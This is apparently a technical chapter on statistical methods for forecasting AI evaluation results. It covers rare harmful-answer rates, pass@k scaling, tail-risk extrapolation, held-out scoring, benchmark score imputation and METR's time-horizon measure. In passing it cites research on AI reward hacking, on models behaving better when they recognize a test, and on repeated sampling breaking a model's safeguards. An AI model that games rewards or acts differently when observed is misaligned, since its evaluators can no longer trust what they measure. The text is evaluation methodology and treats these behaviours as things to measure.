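By the rule of three, zero harmful answers in 500 independent runs are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate of up to about 0.6%, or 6,000 harmful answers in a million queries. The rule is slightly too high for small samples, giving 30% after ten clean runs when the exact bound is 26%. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) predicted that a new OpenAI model would show no new kind of misbehaviour in more than about 0.003% of ChatGPT traffic. Ruling out a higher rate takes about 100,000 independent conversations with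 no such misbehaviour.

The bound is weaker when the runs are clustered. Suppose the 500 runs are five repeats of each of 100 prompts. A share s of all possible prompts can trigger the event, each with probability q per run, and the rest never do. The overall rate is sq. A random prompt triggers the event at least once in five repeats with probability s(1 − (1 − q)^5), and the 3/n rule limits this probability to 3/100. Hence

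sq ≤ 0.03 × q/(1 − (1 − q)^5).

If q is tiny, the bound is still 0.6%. It rises to 1.5% if q is 0.5, and to 3% if the dangerous prompts trigger the event every time. An evaluator who doesn't know q should divide 3 by the number of prompts, not the number of runs. If the 100 prompts are rewordings of ten requests, and the request determines the outcome, there are only ten independent observations and the bound is 26%.

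Repeats help show how many prompts can trigger an event at all. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five open models 313 undisguised harmful requests. The table shows the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer.

| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
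| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

These counts are very sensitive to mistakes by the language model that judged the answers. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag 63% of completely safe requests at least once. The low figure for Olmo suggests the judge made fewer mistakes than that, at least on Olmo's answers. Even so, an evaluator should check the flagged answers by hand before counting a request as dangerous.

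### How pass@k grows when tasks differ

On a single task, the probability that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, which shrinks by the same factor with every attempt. The average over many tasks shrinks much more slowly. If the success probabilities follow a Beta(a, b) distribution, the average failure rate is

1 − pass@k = Γ(a + b)Γ(b + k) / (Γ(b)Γ(a + b + k)) ≈ k^(−a) × Γ(a + b)/Γ(b),

where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial to fractions. With a = 0.4, ten times as many attempts divide the failure rate by only 2.5. After k attempts, most of the unsolved tasks are those with a success probability below about 1/k, and a beta distribution puts a share of tasks roughly proportional to k^(−a) in that range.

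*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) uses this argument to explain a puzzling earlier finding that −log(pass@k), which is close to the failure rate when k is large, often falls as a power of k. The paper confirms that this quantity falls exponentially on each individual problem, both for small models solving 128 mathematics problems and for commercial models facing 159 harmful prompts. It then proves that the average follows a power law with exponent b if the density of success probabilities p near zero is proportional to p^(b−1), and, under mild conditions, only if it is. Llama 3 8B was an exception, with a failure rate that fell faster than any power law. This fits the theory, because repeated attempts broke the model's safeguards on every prompt, so it had no cluster of near-zero success probabilities.

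A forecast for large k therefore depends on the tasks with success probabilities near zero, and a small evaluation provides the least information about those tasks. The beta distribution that fitted the 100-task example well has a = 0.4 and b = 0.27. The table compares its forecasts with the true values, and with the values that would result if the ten impossible tasks had a success probability of 0.001 instead.

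| Attempts | Fitted beta | True pass@k | If the ten tasks had p = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 20 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.96 |

The evaluator has almost no chance of telling the last two columns apart. If each of the ten tasks had a success probability of 0.001 per run, there would still be a 95% chance that all 50 runs of them would fail.

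### Predicting pass@k from a few attempts

The simplest way to forecast is to calculate pass@k for the small values of k that the data allow, plot it on logarithmic axes and extend a straight line. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) points out several faults in this method. The plotted values all come from the same runs, so they aren't independent, and some are much noisier than others. The power law that the straight line represents may hold only at values of k beyond the data, or not at all. In the paper's tests, the line often predicted pass rates above 100%.

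Schaeffer and colleagues had proposed fitting a distribution of success probabilities instead. With 100 repeats, an evaluator can't measure a probability below 0.01, but can count the tasks that probably fall there. Their method sorts tasks into bins by observed pass rate and chooses the distribution that best matches the counts. On synthetic data, its error in the power-law exponent was about a tenth of the error from fitting a straight line. Kazdan and colleagues found that the binning puts too much weight on hard tasks and so underestimates pass@k. They fit a beta-binomial model directly to the number of passes on each task and give the next attempt to whichever task has the fewest passes so far.

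To compare the methods, Kazdan and colleagues simulated 64 tasks with success probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, and used 256 attempts in total to predict pass@1000. We converted their mean squared errors into typical errors in percentage points.

| Method | Equal attempts per task | More attempts on hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Binned beta | 17 points | 5 points |
| Beta-binomial | 0.4 points | 0.2 points |

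This test favours the beta-binomial model, because an even spread is itself a beta distribution. It is also easy, since the true answer is 99.9%. The results on real data are better evidence. Using 10,000 stored attempts per problem as the truth, they found that their method predicted at least as well as the others on programming, mathematics and harmful prompts. For some models, its squared error was less than a tenth of that of the other methods.

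Concentrating on hard tasks makes sense when k, the number of attempts being forecast, is large. Kazdan and colleagues show that, for a simple estimator, the best number of evaluation attempts for a task is proportional to √(p(1 − p)^(2k−1)), where p is the task's success probability. For k = 1 this is Neyman allocation, which favours tasks with p near 0.5. For k = 1,000 it favours tasks with p near 0.0005. They also simulated a benchmark in which half the tasks were impossible. With equal attempts per task, the forecast was too high because the forecasting model could not separate impossible tasks from hard ones. They acknowledge that no number of attempts guarantees a correct forecast if the true distribution of p isn't a beta distribution.

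### Forecasting the worst query

A developer who has tested only 1,000 queries may want to know how dangerous the worst of 100,000 will be. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) start by measuring each query's elicitation probability p, the probability that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. This probability can be above zero even if no sampled answer shows the behaviour. If the behaviour is a specific phrase, the evaluator can calculate p from the model's token probabilities. Otherwise, the evaluator has to estimate it by repeated sampling.

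Jones and colleagues then convert each probability to a score, ψ = −log(−log p). Extreme-value theory, the study of the largest values in a sample, suggests that for many distributions the share of queries scoring above ψ satisfies

log(share above ψ) ≈ cψ + d

when ψ is high. They estimate c and d from the ten highest scores and extend the line. Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.0006, and one in 1,000 has at least 0.011. These are scores of −2 and −1.5, so each tenfold increase in queries adds 0.5. The line then predicts 0.066 for the worst query in 10,000 and 0.19 for the worst in 100,000.

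The tests used 100 to 1,000 evaluation queries and up to 90,000 new ones. For specific harmful outputs, the straight-line forecasts of the highest probability were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fitted a log-normal distribution to all the queries was off by 2.4 orders. The straight-line forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders on average. Forecasts of how many queries would exceed a given probability were more accurate, with an average error of about 0.8 orders, compared with 3.3 to 4.0 for the log-normal method.

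The largest deployment in any of these tests was about 1,000 times the size of the evaluation. Nobody has checked an extrapolation from 1,000 queries to a billion, which would extend the line by six orders of magnitude. The queries for each topic came from one language model following one instruction, so they were probably more alike than real users' queries.

The method did worse in a later test on real users' prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied it to prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of conversations, to forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, which is the dangerous kind of error because it understates the risk. The models come from only two families and share one source of prompts, so this is weaker evidence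 than eleven independent failures.

Schwarzer and Niekum attribute such errors partly to noise in the few highest scores, which on its own usually makes the forecast too high. The forecast is too low if the true curve bends upwards, or if the evaluation lacks a rare kind of query. In one of their experiments, optimized attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts. A random sample of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing none of these attacks, in which case the scores of the ordinary prompts give little information about the worst case. A sample of 891 prompts has a 94% chance of containing at least one attack.

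They propose training the model itself so that its risk scores follow the line. This reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of between 14 and 60 in two artificial settings, but the largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters. They also warn that training against a risk score can make the score a worse measure of risk.

### Why the data can't check the shape of the tail

The straight line assumes a particular tail shape. Extreme-value theory describes the shape with a parameter ξ, which is 0 for the straight line, positive for a heavier tail and negative for a tail with an upper limit. An estimate of ξ from m extreme scores has a standard error of roughly (1 + ξ)/√m, or 0.32 for ten scores near ξ = 0. In the example above, starting from the one-in-100 score with the same initial slope, the worst query in 100,000 has an elicitation probability of 0.02 if ξ = −0.3 and 0.95 if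 ξ = 0.3, and ten scores are too few to distinguish reliably between these two values of ξ.

Estimates from larger samples can be misleading too. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, compared the toxicity of a small model's answers with and without noise added to its input. With 2,000 prompts, of which 100 counted as extreme, the estimates of ξ differed by 0.28, and a goodness-of-fit test detected no problem. With 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank to 0.009. Zhou calculates that detecting a difference of 0.10 takes about 31,400 prompts per condition. The estimates also depended on the scale used to measure toxicity. On a scale from 0 to 1, scores piled up against the upper limit, so ξ came out around 0.9 to 1.2, which suggested very heavy tails. After Zhou converted the scores to log odds, the estimates were between −0.18 and 0.

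Evaluators can avoid some of this extrapolation by making rare events more common and then correcting the estimate. In importance sampling, they draw answers from an altered model that misbehaves more often, and weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. Angell and colleagues estimated probabilities around 0.0001 with 500 samples, although 500 samples from the original model would contain no such event 95% of the time. But the method requires the original model's probability for each answer, which an outside evaluator may not have.

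The method in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) requires only the model's answers. It finds the prompts with the most extreme answers, generates similar prompts, and repeats. If each stage keeps the most extreme tenth, four stages reach events with a probability of one in 10,000. Schwarzer and Niekum object that both approaches deliberately cause many failures, which may be dangerous if the failures are severe.

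### When the queries, the attempts or the system change

All these probabilities depend on which queries people send. Eshra and colleagues generated their prompts from a mathematical distribution over another model's vocabulary, and their estimates varied substantially when they changed that distribution, so they don't present the estimates as rates of failure in use. Angell and colleagues found that harmless-looking rewordings of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by orders of magnitude. When Schwarzer and Niekum fitted the line only to the mildest family of prompts and used it to forecast results for the others, the squared error rose from 3.1 to 13.8.

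Using real traffic reduces this problem. Williams and colleagues took past ChatGPT conversations, had the new model write the next answer, and measured how often it misbehaved. Across 60 combinations of misbehaviour and release, the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rate after release. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for a form of reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its training rewards it. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the observed rate was 35.2. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real environments, such as tools that behaved differently, rather than from changes in what users asked. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

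Attempts may also depend on one another. Suppose one server session in 100 has a fault that makes every attempt in it succeed, and attempts never succeed otherwise. The average success probability is 0.01, but 1,000 attempts in one session have only a 1% chance of any success. Dependence can also make success more likely, as when an attacker learns from earlier failures. If the success probability starts at 0.001 and rises by 0.001 after each failure, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 99.5%, compared with 10% if the probability stays at 0.001. Kazdan and colleagues explicitly exclude attempts that learn from earlier failures from their method, and Jones and colleagues tested only attackers who don't adapt.

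The system can adapt as well. A forecast based on the original system will be too high if the provider later patches a weakness or blocks a persistent attacker, and too low if the model behaves better when it recognizes a test. Williams and colleagues found that the model suspected a test about as rarely in their simulated conversations as in real traffic, and much less often than in traditional evaluations.

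## Testing predictions on data the model has not seen

A model fitted to evaluation runs can describe those runs well and still predict new ones badly. Analysts therefore hold back part of the data, fit the model to the rest, and score its predictions on the part they held back. The meaning of a good score depends on which data they held back.

| Held out | Question the test answers | What must stay out of the fitting data |
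|---|---|---|
| New repeats of known tasks | Will this system pass this task next time? | The held-out runs |
| New tasks | How will it do on similar tasks? | Every repeat of the held-out tasks |
| New task families | How will it do on another kind of task? | Every task in the family, including rewordings |
| New systems | How will a different system do? | Every version and close relative of the system |

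A model can do well on new repeats of the same tasks just by storing each task's pass rate. In the running example, such a model could predict only the 60% average for a task outside the 100, and only the old system's results for a new system.

Splitting the data at random can hide this weakness. If an analyst holds out 100 of the 500 runs at random, more than 99% of them will have another run of the same task in the fitting data. The test then measures how well the model predicts new repeats of tasks it was fitted on. Holding out whole tasks fixes this but can leave a similar problem. If the 100 tasks form 20 groups of five similar tasks, and the analyst holds out 20 tasks at random, more than 99% of those will have a similar task in the fitting data. The analyst should keep each group of similar tasks, and each group of related systems, on the same side of the split. If the model is meant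 to forecast the behaviour of future systems, the fitting data should also end before the held-out systems were released.

### Scoring a probability forecast

Let f be the forecast probability of a pass, and let y be 1 if the system passes and 0 if it fails. Two common scores for a single forecast are

Brier score = (f − y)²,

log score = −[y log f + (1 − y) log(1 − f)].

Analysts average Brier scores and log scores over the held-out runs, and lower is better. A forecast that gives the system a 0.8 probability of passing gets a Brier score of 0.04 if the system passes and 0.64 if it fails. The log scores for the same two outcomes are 0.22 and 1.61.

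Both are proper scoring rules, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by stating the true probability. For the Brier score, if the true probability is p, the expected score is

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = p(1 − p) + (f − p)².

The second term is zero only when f equals p. The AUC lacks this property because it measures only how well forecasts rank passes above failures, so halving every probability leaves it unchanged.

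The log score penalises confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. If the system fails, a forecast of 1 gets an infinite log score but a Brier score of only 1. Raw pass rates are therefore dangerous as forecasts, because a task that the system happened to pass in all five repeats would get a forecast of 1. Partial pooling would keep that forecast below 1.

### The error no forecaster can remove

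Averaged over tasks, the expected Brier score is the run-to-run variance W plus the average squared error of the forecast probabilities. W is 0.096 in the running example, so even a forecaster who knows every pᵢ exactly scores 0.096 on single runs. Always forecasting 0.60 scores 0.24, because it adds the between-task variance B of 0.144. (The log scores are 0.30 and 0.67.)

| Forecast for the next run of a task | Expected Brier score | Variance explained |
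|---|---|---|
| Always 0.60 | 0.240 | 0% |
| Result of one earlier run | 0.192 | 20% |
| Pass rate in five earlier runs | 0.115 | 52% |
| The same rate after partial pooling | 0.113 | 53% |
| True success probability | 0.096 | 60% |

The share of variance explained is 1 − (forecast's score)/0.24. Its maximum is 1 − W/(B + W), which equals the intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.60. If the analyst predicts the average of five repeats instead of a single run, the noise in the target falls to W/5 and the maximum rises to 0.144/0.163, or 0.88.

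A weak fit to single runs may therefore reflect noise in the target. If noise makes up 40% of the variance in single runs, a model that explains 45% of the variance has captured three quarters of the predictable part. The same forecasts would explain 66% of the variance in five-run averages. Without repeats, the analyst can't estimate the run-to-run variance W, and so can't distinguish a noisy target from a poor model. On the hardest GAIA questions, GPT-4o's ICC was 0.30, so no forecast could explain more than 30% of the variance in its single runs.

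If a model in the example explained 75% of the variance in single runs on a large test set, its fit would be above the ceiling, and the analyst should look for a leak. The predictors might include something recorded during the run itself, such as the length of the agent's transcript.

The same arithmetic shows why success on new repeats says so little about new systems. Suppose the analyst knows system A's success probabilities exactly and uses them to predict system B, which has the same mean and variances. If the two systems' probabilities have a correlation of ρ across tasks, the expected Brier score is

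0.096 + 2 × 0.144 × (1 − ρ).

This is 0.154 when ρ is 0.8. At 0.5 it is 0.24, no better than always forecasting 0.60, and below that it is worse.

### Predicting a task from what it demands

To predict success on a new task, a predictive model needs information about that task. DeepSeek-R1's average of 79.8% on AIME mathematics problems, for example, gives the same forecast for the easiest problem and the hardest. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to argue for predicting from the demands of each question.

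They wrote 18 rubrics, covering abilities such as logical reasoning, branches of knowledge, and features such as how unusual the question is. A language model applies the rubrics and rates each question from 0 to 5 or more on each scale. A well-known psychology puzzle, in which Sally looks for a marble that Anne moved while Sally was away, might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. A further rating records how hard the answer is to guess.

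The resulting collection, ADeLe (for "annotated demand levels"), has 16,108 questions of 63 types from 20 benchmarks. After running a system on it, an analyst can train an "assessor", a small model that predicts from the ratings whether that system will answer a question correctly. The ratings can also help explain a failure. If a system has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, the system will probably fail because its ability on the second scale is too low.

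Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues used demand ratings, which score how much of each ability a question requires, to predict the performance of 15 language models. The ratings gave better forecasts than fine-tuned language models or predictors based on embeddings, which are numerical summaries of a question's text. Their advantage was clearest on types of question and whole benchmarks absent from the fitting data. A likely reason is that an embedding can help a predictor identify a question's benchmark and rely on how hard that benchmark was, which is useless for a new benchmark. A rating of 4 for logical reasoning, however, is meant to have the same meaning on every benchmark.

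An assessor that beats these alternatives may still be far from the accuracy ceiling, which depends on each system's run-to-run variance. Some of the accuracy comes from the format of the questions. The researchers expect three of the ratings, for unusualness, length and guessability, to account for an important part of what is predictable. A forecast can be right because a question is multiple-choice, even if it reveals little about the system's abilities. Each assessor learns from its own system's results, so these tests cover new tasks and new task families but not new systems. A new system has to run the collection before an assessor can be trained for it.

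### Do task difficulties survive translation?

A translated benchmark is a mild case of a new task family, since only the language changes. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) fitted item response models separately to each language version of the arithmetic benchmark MGSM (11 languages) and of a set of 400 exam questions from Global MMLU (seven languages). The responses came from about 100 open models with fewer than 20 billion parameters.

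If difficulty is a property of the question, each language should rank the questions in a similar order. On MGSM, the average rank correlation between two languages was 0.50 for difficulty under the one-parameter model but only 0.10 for the slopes of the two-parameter model. To check how much of this disagreement came from noise in the estimated slopes, Dhar and colleagues split the models into two halves and fitted the slopes separately to each half in the same language. The two sets of slopes had an average correlation of 0.61, so noise does not explain most of the disagreement between languages.

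They then looked for questions that were easier or harder than in English, after allowing for each language's overall difficulty. On average, 48% of the tested MGSM questions and 32% of the tested MMLU questions had shifted significantly. The MMLU figure ranged from 21% for Spanish to 69% for Swahili. These percentages exclude the most stable quarter of the questions, which the researchers used to align the scales. If none of those shifted, about 36% of all MGSM questions did. Across both benchmarks, the average shift would change a 50% chance of success by about 22 percentage points.

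Rankings of language models held up better. Dhar and colleagues fitted the item response models to 80% of the language models and used the results to pick the most informative half of the questions. They checked whether that half ranked the remaining language models in the same order as the full benchmark. When they picked the questions in one language and tested them in another, the one-parameter model gave a typical rank correlation of 0.95 on MGSM and 0.88 on MMLU. The two-parameter model gave 0.96 and 0.78.

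The MGSM result is weak evidence that difficulties carry over, because a random half of the questions also gives about 0.96, as any half shares many of its results with the full set. On MMLU a random half gives only about 0.70, but choosing questions by their average accuracy worked as well as the one-parameter model. An analyst can therefore reuse English difficulties with some confidence to rank models in another language, but not to predict success on a particular translated question.

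### Filling in the missing scores

Developers report scores on dozens of benchmarks, and many of those scores are correlated across models. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, which filled 23% of the model-by-benchmark table. They then tested how well an analyst could predict the missing scores.

Their method, BenchPress, converts percentage scores to log odds, standardizes each benchmark, and then fits

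predicted score = overall mean + model offset + benchmark offset + u₁v₁ + u₂v₂.

Each model has two u values, and each benchmark has two v values. The offsets describe how strong the model is and how hard the benchmark is, and the products allow for models that are unusually good at certain kinds of benchmark. A closely related method predicted hidden scores less accurately when it used more than two products.

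In their main test, Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid a random half of each model's known scores and predicted them from the rest of the table. The median error over all hidden scores was 4.6 points, compared with about 10 points for a forecast that used only each benchmark's average. The median of each model's median percentage error was 7.6%, or about 4.6 points on a score of 60. Some of this error is noise in the scores themselves. They note that scores can differ by 1 to 3 points between repeated runs, and by more than 5 between harnesses.

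Some forecasts missed by much more than the median error. The 90% prediction intervals were about 27 points wide, so a forecast of 60% would have an interval of roughly 46% to 74%. That may be precise enough to decide whether a benchmark is worth running, but not to compare two leading models.

Predicting a model's scores is trivial if the table contains near-copies of that model, so the researchers kept one setting per model and one version of most benchmarks. Similar models still helped, as predictions got significantly worse when the researchers removed models whose scores had a correlation of at least 0.95 with those of the model being predicted. Removing other models from the same developer had no clear effect.

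Another possible leak arose when GPT-5.5 predicted the hidden scores from those of five similar models. Its median error was 3.5 points with the names of the models and benchmarks, and 4.7 without them. With the names, it could use what it had learned about the models in training, possibly including the published scores it was supposed to predict.

BenchPress predicts scores on some benchmarks much less accurately than on others. The paper reports separate results for 49 benchmarks, and 14 of these had median errors above 15%. Errors were larger when scores varied widely between models, when few models had taken the benchmark, or when no other benchmark correlated closely with it. In a simpler test, Zeng and Papailiopoulos predicted scores on each benchmark from the one most correlated with it. A suite of safety tests had the weakest match, with a correlation of 0.62, followed by a long-context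 test, MRCR v1, with 0.68. Predictions for ComplexFuncBench, a test of using software functions, had a median error of 11 points. Very high correlations can also be unreliable. Two unrelated benchmarks, one of professional work and one of web search, had a correlation of 0.99, but only five models had taken both.

Models were hard to predict when they scored low, didn't use extended reasoning, had few known scores or had no close match in the table. Ten of the 84 models had median errors above 15%.

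The paper's most practical claim is that five benchmarks are enough to predict the rest of a model's scores to within 3.9 points. This figure is optimistic because it counts the five known scores as predictions with zero error, and because the researchers chose the five benchmarks using the same table on which they measured the error. They warn against reading the figure as a test on new data.

### Predicting later models

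A stricter test is to predict each model's scores using only models released before it. Zeng and Papailiopoulos did this for 27 models, from DeepSeek-R1 to GPT-5.1, also giving BenchPress one, five or ten of each model's own scores. The typical error was 9.2 points with one score, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten.

The last figure is misleading because the calculation again counts the revealed scores as having zero error. Grok 3 Beta had 21 known scores. With ten revealed, the median of the 21 errors is at most the smallest of the 11 errors on hidden scores, so the model's reported error of 0.5 points does not measure the error of a typical prediction. The six models with 24 or fewer known scores had reported errors of 0.5 to 1.8 points, while the three with more than 60 had errors of 4.2 to 5.7. The effect is much smaller with five revealed scores, so 4.8 points is only slightly too low.

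Five scores from a new model are enough for a rough forecast of its other scores, at least over that period. The forecast gets worse as the fitting data get older. When the researchers predicted scores for the newest third of the models, their errors were significantly larger if they fitted on the oldest third than if they fitted on the middle third. They also cite Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), who found that such predictions are reliable only when the new model performs similarly to the models used for fitting.

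Scaling fits are used for the harder problem of predicting how stronger models will perform on a particular task. They relate performance on that task to a model's size, training compute or general capability, and extend the curve to stronger models. In one version, by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), the analyst summarizes each model's results on a fixed set of standard benchmarks as a few capability measures, then fits a separate curve for each task.

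Zeng and Papailiopoulos tried this scaling method on their own table, and it was less accurate than BenchPress. Its median error was 5.9 points with capability measures from the eight most common benchmarks, and 12.2 points when they instead filled in the whole table before fitting. BenchPress's error was 4.6 points. But the hidden scores belonged to models of all strengths, many with close peers in the table, so this was a test of filling gaps. The scaling method also assumes nearly complete data, and 77% of this table was empty. Zeng and Papailiopoulos consider the scaling method the better choice for predicting a stronger model from weaker ones alone.

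The positive result for the 27 later models doesn't settle that question either, because BenchPress already had some of each new model's scores. To test whether a scaling curve can forecast results, an analyst would have to fit it only to weaker, earlier models, fix the predictions before running the new model, and score every task, including those where the curve failed.

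## METR's time horizon as a worked case

METR, a non-profit organization in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, publishes one of the best-known predictive models of AI capability. A system's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR's model predicts the system will succeed half the time, where length is the time a skilled person needs to do the task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure and found that the horizons of leading systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the system works on them, which is usually much less time than a person would need.

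METR's headline time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, is 12 hours. Reasonable changes to the analysis of the same runs can lower it to about 5 hours.

### From runs to a headline

The current task set, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks. Most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. One of the shortest, which takes a person 3 seconds, is to identify the shell script among four files. A 56-minute task is to work out from examples how data files should be converted, then write a program that converts them. An 8-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster. No task is longer than 30 hours.

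METR pays professionals to attempt the tasks and takes the geometric mean of how long the successful attempts took. Where it has no usable times, it uses estimates. Each AI system then attempts each task several times, typically eight, and METR marks every attempt as a pass or a failure.

Alexander Barry sets out the statistical model in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, a March 2026 note for METR. For a task that takes people a time t,

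P(pass) = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ is again the logistic function.

Here h is the system's 50% horizon, the value of t at which the probability of success is 50%, and the slope β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This is an item response model with log h as the ability and log t as the difficulty. METR sets the difficulties by timing people, which fixes the location and scale that such models usually leave open and lets METR report ability in hours.

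With h = 12 hours and β = 0.6, the predicted success rate is 98% for a one-minute task, 82% for a one-hour task and 37% for a 30-hour task. Most of the lower half of this curve therefore lies beyond the longest task in the suite.

METR fits each system separately, choosing h and β to maximize

Σ wᵢ[Sᵢ log Pᵢ + (1 − Sᵢ) log(1 − Pᵢ)],

where Sᵢ is the observed pass rate on task i and Pᵢ is the predicted one. The weight wᵢ is 1 divided by the square root of the number of tasks in the family. In a family of 16, each task has a weight of 1/4, so the whole family counts as four tasks. The formula uses pass rates rather than counts, so a task with eight attempts has no more influence than a task with six.

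METR uses a bootstrap to estimate the margin of error. In each round, it draws task families at random with replacement, then tasks within those families, then attempts at those tasks, and refits the curve. The middle 95% of the horizons from thousands of rounds forms the interval. Because each round uses a different mix of tasks, the interval reflects how the horizon might vary with a new suite of the same kind, as an interval for generalized accuracy does. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the interval for Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours.

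The same curve gives a horizon for any other success rate. Setting P to 0.8 and solving for t gives

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β).

If the 50% horizon is 12 hours, the 80% horizon is 1.2 hours with a slope of 0.6 and 2.1 hours with a slope of 0.8. These slopes are illustrative, but 0.6 is close to the fitted value for Opus 4.6, whose 80% horizon is about 1 hour 10 minutes.

The fitted curve has only two parameters, so the 80% horizon isn't an independent measurement. In *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*, a January 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa points out that better results on very long tasks can lower a system's 80% horizon, because they flatten the whole curve. He adds that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, with errors in far fewer than 1% of them.

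### Why a flatter curve gives a longer horizon

Until 3 March 2026, METR's fitting program mistakenly subtracted a penalty proportional to β², which favoured small slopes and made every curve too flat.

Suppose a system passes 75% of two-hour tasks. Its success rate falls to 50% on tasks of 7.9 hours if its slope is 0.8, and on tasks of 12.5 hours if its slope is 0.6. Flattening the curve therefore lengthens the horizon of a strong system, which passes most of the tasks in the suite, and shortens the horizon of a weak one. Removing the penalty reduced recent systems' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

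A few failures on easy tasks have a similar effect. Barry changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to passes and refitted the model. Although these results were strictly better than the real ones, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled to over 2 hours.

This happens because the log score heavily penalises confident mistakes. The original curve gives a one-minute task a 1.9% chance of failure, so an actual failure there adds a penalty of 4.0. The steeper curve that fits the altered data has a slope of about 0.95 and gives only a 0.25% chance, so the same failure would add 6.0. Flattening the curve reduces these penalties, and there are too few very long tasks to constrain the long-task end. An agent that occasionally fails a trivial task can therefore get a longer horizon than one that doesn't.

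Barry tried other fitting methods that are less sensitive to easy tasks. One caps the success rate at 99.5%, so that some failures are always expected. Others use curves with thicker tails, minimize squared error instead of the log score, or smooth the observed pass rates without assuming a formula. Across the reasonable methods, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80% horizon by a factor of 2. Most other systems' horizons varied less because they were further from the suite's longest tasks.

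To compare the curves, Barry left out one task family at a time, fitted each system's curve to its other results, and predicted the missing family. Using a single slope for all systems gave the best predictions by both squared error and log score. The noise in estimating a separate slope for each system evidently outweighed any real differences between slopes. With the shared slope, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon is about 8.4 hours. This test supports the shared slope for new families of the same kind, but it can't show which curve is right for tasks longer than 30 hours.

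### The tasks and the human times

About 15% of the tasks are public, so a developer could have trained on them. When Barry removed these tasks, most systems' 50% horizons changed by no more than 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of this drop came from RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks that METR rates at 8 hours each. Opus 4.6 passed three of them every time and a fourth in 86% of attempts. The previous version, Opus 4.5, had passed the same four at rates from 0% to 50%.

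Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorized them. Opus 4.6 also does unusually well on other tasks that involve optimizing a program, so Barry thinks the gain is probably real. Whether or not it is, about five of the 228 tasks account for most of a 40% difference.

The choice of tasks also affects the trend. In January 2026, METR added 73 tasks to its suite, removed 15 and updated 53. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while that of a November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR changed its harness at the same time, but a separate comparison showed that this had a relatively small effect. METR concluded that the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, so the old and new horizons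 estimate slightly different quantities.

Human times are uncertain too, especially for long tasks. METR had measured times for only 5 of the 31 tasks rated at 8 hours or more. Barry estimates that 80% of individual human attempts are within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and that 80% of estimated times are within a factor of 4. The geometric mean of four attempts would be within a factor of about 1.7 80% of the time.

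These errors bias the fit. The longest recorded task times tend to be overestimates, which lengthens the estimated horizons of the strongest systems. Random errors also weaken the measured relation between task length and success, which flattens the fitted curve.

Barry estimated the size of the effect by simulation and extrapolation, a method known as SIMEX. He added further random errors to the human times, refitted the model to 200 altered datasets at each noise level, and described the results with

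horizon with λ extra units of noise = observed horizon × e^(kλ),

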